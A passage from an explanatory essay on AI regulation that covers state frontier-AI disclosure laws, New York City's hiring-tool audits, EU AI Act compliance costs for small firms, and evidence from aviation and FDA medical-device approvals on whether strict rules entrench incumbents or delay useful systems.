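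State laws on frontier AI mostly require disclosure. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents. The developers set their own risk thresholds. OpenAI (2026) has published a framework explaining how its practices fit California's law and the EU's code for general-purpose AI. New York's frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, takes effect in January 2027.

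New York City requires a yearly independent audit of software that helps employers choose whom to hire. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and races but does not measure how often it is wrong, and no result disqualifies a tool. When Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers in 2024, they found published audits from only 18. Some of the others may not have used such tools, but outsiders cannot tell which, because employers largely decide for themselves whether the law applies.

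### Do strict rules protect incumbents or delay useful systems?

Large companies can afford compliance more easily than small ones. A study for the European Commission estimated that a company without a quality management system would have to spend €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up under the AI Act. That could be a start-up's entire budget for a product. There is some evidence that earlier European rules favored large companies. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg found that after the EU's data protection law took effect in 2018, websites used 15% fewer outside technology suppliers and the market for these suppliers became 17% more concentrated.

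Aviation is also a warning about market concentration, since two companies make most of the world's large airliners. The cost of developing an aircraft probably explains more of this than certification does, but a regulator with only one large domestic manufacturer may still find it hard to be strict with it. Lawmakers can protect small companies by exempting them, as California does by reserving its main duties for AI developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. This works for rules about frontier training, which is expensive anyway, but it would make no sense for reactor software, which is just as dangerous when a small company makes it.

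Delay does serious harm where a new system would save lives. Bezzecchi and colleagues warn that if the FAA and EASA demand different evidence, manufacturers may have to certify everything twice and could give up on useful machine learning. They work for manufacturers, but they argue for common rules rather than weaker ones. The FDA had authorised more than 1,200 AI-enabled medical devices by mid-2025, which suggests that regulation need not keep AI out. However, it authorised most of them after their manufacturers showed that they resembled a device already on sale, so the number is poor evidence that strict review can be fast.

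Better evidence comes from a 2017 study of approval times for high-risk medical devices by the economist Ariel Stern. The first company to bring a new type of device to the FDA waited about seven months (34%) longer for approval than the companies that followed, and small companies were less likely to go first. The delay had little to do with how novel the technology was. Approval became considerably faster once the FDA had published objective guidelines on what companies had to show for that type of device. Regulators may therefore save AI developers time, as well as keep inadequate systems out, by stating how reliable a system must be and what evidence they will accept.
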